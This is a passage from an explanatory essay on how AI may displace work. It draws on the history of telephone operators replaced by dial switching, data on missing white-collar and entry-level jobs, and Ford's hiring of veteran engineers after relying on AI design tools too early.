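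A smooth average can hide sudden changes in single tasks. Suppose that each month AI goes from 0% to 100% success on a different one of ten tasks. The average rises by ten percentage points a month, but the people who do any one task see AI go from always failing at it to always succeeding within a month. Mertens and colleagues could hardly have detected such jumps, because they collected only about nine ratings per task, spread over different models. They found mostly similar improvements when they looked at groups of occupations separately, but a group such as management contains hundreds of tasks, so its average can hide jumps too.

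People can also lose a task suddenly when AI improves at it smoothly, because the firm switches to AI only when the success rate reaches the level it requires. Success varies little with task length, so tasks of very different lengths could reach that level at nearly the same time, unless the longer ones also had to meet a higher standard. During the study, the best models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about five minutes, but the length of task they could do at any given success rate doubled about every 2.7 months. At that pace, a firm that required 80% success could go from using AI for five-minute tasks to using it for eight-hour tasks in about a year and a half.

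The ratings measure what AI can do, and firms may be much slower to use it. Each example came with all the information the model needed, which a real firm might have to collect from several people and systems. The answers were also short, at no more than 700 words. An experienced worker had to read every answer to judge whether it was acceptable, and the success rates don't account for that time.

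### Telephone operators, city by city

Telephone operators are the best historical test of sudden job loss, because the new technology replaced them one city at a time. Until the late 1910s, operators connected almost all American calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which dominated the industry, then began to install mechanical switches and give customers telephones with dials.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find when cities' telephone exchanges switched from operators to dial service. They studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, where all customers usually switched at once, and compared the 261 that had switched by 1940 with the rest. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the switch itself took only minutes. The number of young women working as operators in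 a city immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

National figures from the same study give a very different impression.

| Year | Share of AT&T's telephones with a dial | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at other employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Just starting | 135,000 | 6,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 23,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 41,000 |

Telephone companies employed 35% more operators in 1930 than in 1920, even though a third of AT&T's telephones no longer needed one for local calls. The network was growing, and operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Hotels, hospitals and large firms also hired more operators for their own switchboards. The national totals for 1930, taken alone, would have suggested that automation had not harmed operators.

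The last AT&T telephones did not get dials until 1978, almost 60 years after the first. The Massachusetts mill town of Lawrence switched to dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. City size was by far the best predictor of when a city switched, because the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of customers. In Feigenbaum and Gross's threshold model, automatic switches paid off only in cities above a certain size, and that size fell as the technology improved.

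This supports the prediction of sharp local breaks on different dates. It is weak evidence on whether tolerance for errors and review costs determine which tasks are automated first, since the task was the same everywhere. The task was also unusually easy to check. A caller who reached the wrong person knew at once, so the telephone company didn't need anyone to review the machine's connections.

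### Who lost work, and who found it

To see what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to find the same women in successive censuses, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and compared both groups with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about eight percentage points less likely to work as telephone company operators, a drop of about a third from the share who would otherwise have stayed. Women over 25 fared worst and were about seven points less likely to have any job. The operators who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

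These effects look small beside a 50% to 80% fall in young operators, partly because many women would have left within ten years anyway. Turnover reached 40% a year, and at that rate only 22% of an exchange's operators would remain after three years of preparation for the switch. Census data also miss hardship that ended before the next census. In a survey by the US Women's Bureau that Feigenbaum and Gross cite, 51 of 78 displaced operators had found work a year later, 18 of them at the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before.

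Young women who entered the labour market after a city automated its telephone exchanges did much better. Their overall employment rate did not fall, even though operating had provided about 2% of young women's jobs and had been one of the most common ways for the youngest to start work. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed such staff before, and others took lower-paid jobs such as serving food.

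The remaining operator jobs went to older women, because the calls that still needed a person required more experience. Women and girls aged 16 to 25 made up 69% of telephone company operators in 1920 and 28% in 1940. Young programmers' share of jobs may now be shrinking for a similar reason.

Today's young workers may not find other jobs as easily. The mechanical switch replaced one occupation and could not do other office work, such as typing. If AI improves across most text-based work at once, as Mertens and colleagues find, a displaced worker who moves to another office job may have to compete with AI there too. However, Feigenbaum and Gross point out that local operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers who may be at risk today.

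### Whether automation comes in recessions

Even without a threshold, job losses could come in bursts if firms automate mainly in recessions. A firm that has dismissed people because sales fell may reorganise around machines and never hire them back. When profits are high, managers may put off such an unpopular reorganisation.

The telephone evidence supports only part of this argument. AT&T invested less in new switches during the Great Depression, which slowed automation. But automation did more harm where the Depression had weakened demand for workers. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the loss of operators' jobs in those places seemed to outweigh the growth of other work.

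Imas also notes that firms are much more likely to automate when labour becomes more expensive, which tends to happen in booms. AI may still spread faster in a recession than telephone switches did, because a firm can rent it by the month and doesn't have to rebuild an exchange. A firm that is short of cash could cut its wage bill without a large investment.

### The missing white-collar jobs

If firms respond to AI by not replacing people who leave, the losses should appear first as weak hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes this pattern, citing a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000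 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

This fits the insurer that lets its staff shrink as people leave, but it also fits other explanations. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline started long before AI threatened more widespread job losses. Whatever its cause, the decline has been gradual, since a fall of 700,000 is only about 2% in more than three years.

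The estimated size of the gap also depends on what researchers assume would have happened otherwise. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year and finds a shortfall of about 3 million jobs. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, so even closely connected researchers can get estimates that differ by a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from which industries they count.

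Entry-level hiring is a slightly better test, because a general slowdown should affect industries whether or not they use AI. According to Irwin and Brown, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. The effect is small, though. If a fifth of postings were normally for beginners, the share would have fallen from 20% to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The industries that use AI most may also be the ones that hired too many people during the pandemic.

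Earlier evidence from individual firms is mixed. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cites a 13% fall in hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 at US companies that adopted AI, but effects of less than 1% in Denmark. Employers in both countries can use the same models, so the difference probably comes more from how firms hire or how researchers measured the effect than from what AI can do.

Several broad studies find little or no harm. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports research by the Budget Lab at Yale on the mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers expected that large-scale automation by AI would reduce the number of people in the jobs at greatest risk, but they found the mix broadly stable. However, the period ended in 2025, before many of the most capable agents appeared. A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is also only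 about 1% of US employment, so a real shortfall of that size could barely change the overall mix.

Researchers at the University of Maryland (2026) analysed 155 million US job postings since 2018 and found no evidence that AI was reducing overall demand for labour. They thought it might even be creating opportunities for new graduates. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers in which 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they had reduced it. But these are percentages of employers, so a small company that hired two more graduates counts as much as a bank that hired 500 fewer.

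These findings can all be true, since total demand for workers can hold up while some kinds of office work shrink, and AI can cause some of that decline without causing most of it. None of the figures track both an AI's error rate and the human hours spent on the same task, so they can't confirm or rule out thresholds. A firm that recorded both, along with its hiring for that task, could show whether people stopped checking the AI's work at a particular error rate and how long afterward the jobs disappeared.

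### Ford's veteran engineers

A firm may also rely on AI before the technology is good enough, and then need people again. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to train junior staff and fix AI tools that weren't working well (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly believed that giving its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality product. The veterans now run compulsory weekly reviews to find likely faults in a design before the part reaches a factory.

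It is unclear whether Ford was rehiring people it had replaced with AI, as news coverage often suggested. According to Quartz (2026), many of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge, but this doesn't mean that AI pushed them out. Some of the 350 came from suppliers. Rosenholtz reports in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that Ford later said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", so others may never have left. The case is therefore better evidence that Ford relied on AI too early than that it dismissed people too early.

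That mistake is risky in car design because a fault may not show until thousands of customers are driving the car. By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year. One Ford recall in 2025 covered nearly 700,000 vehicles at an estimated cost of $570 million, or about $800 each. It is unclear how many of these recalls had anything to do with AI. But a company that drops an expert check on its designs may save money for years before it discovers the cost of the faults the check would have caught.

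Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. Its executives give much of the credit to experienced staff, though the company also made other changes. It still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. Ford has kept using AI on the assembly line, where more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check for faults such as a loose hose and alert a worker who can fix the problem before the part moves on. A missed fault or a false alarm there costs much less than a flaw in the design of every car.
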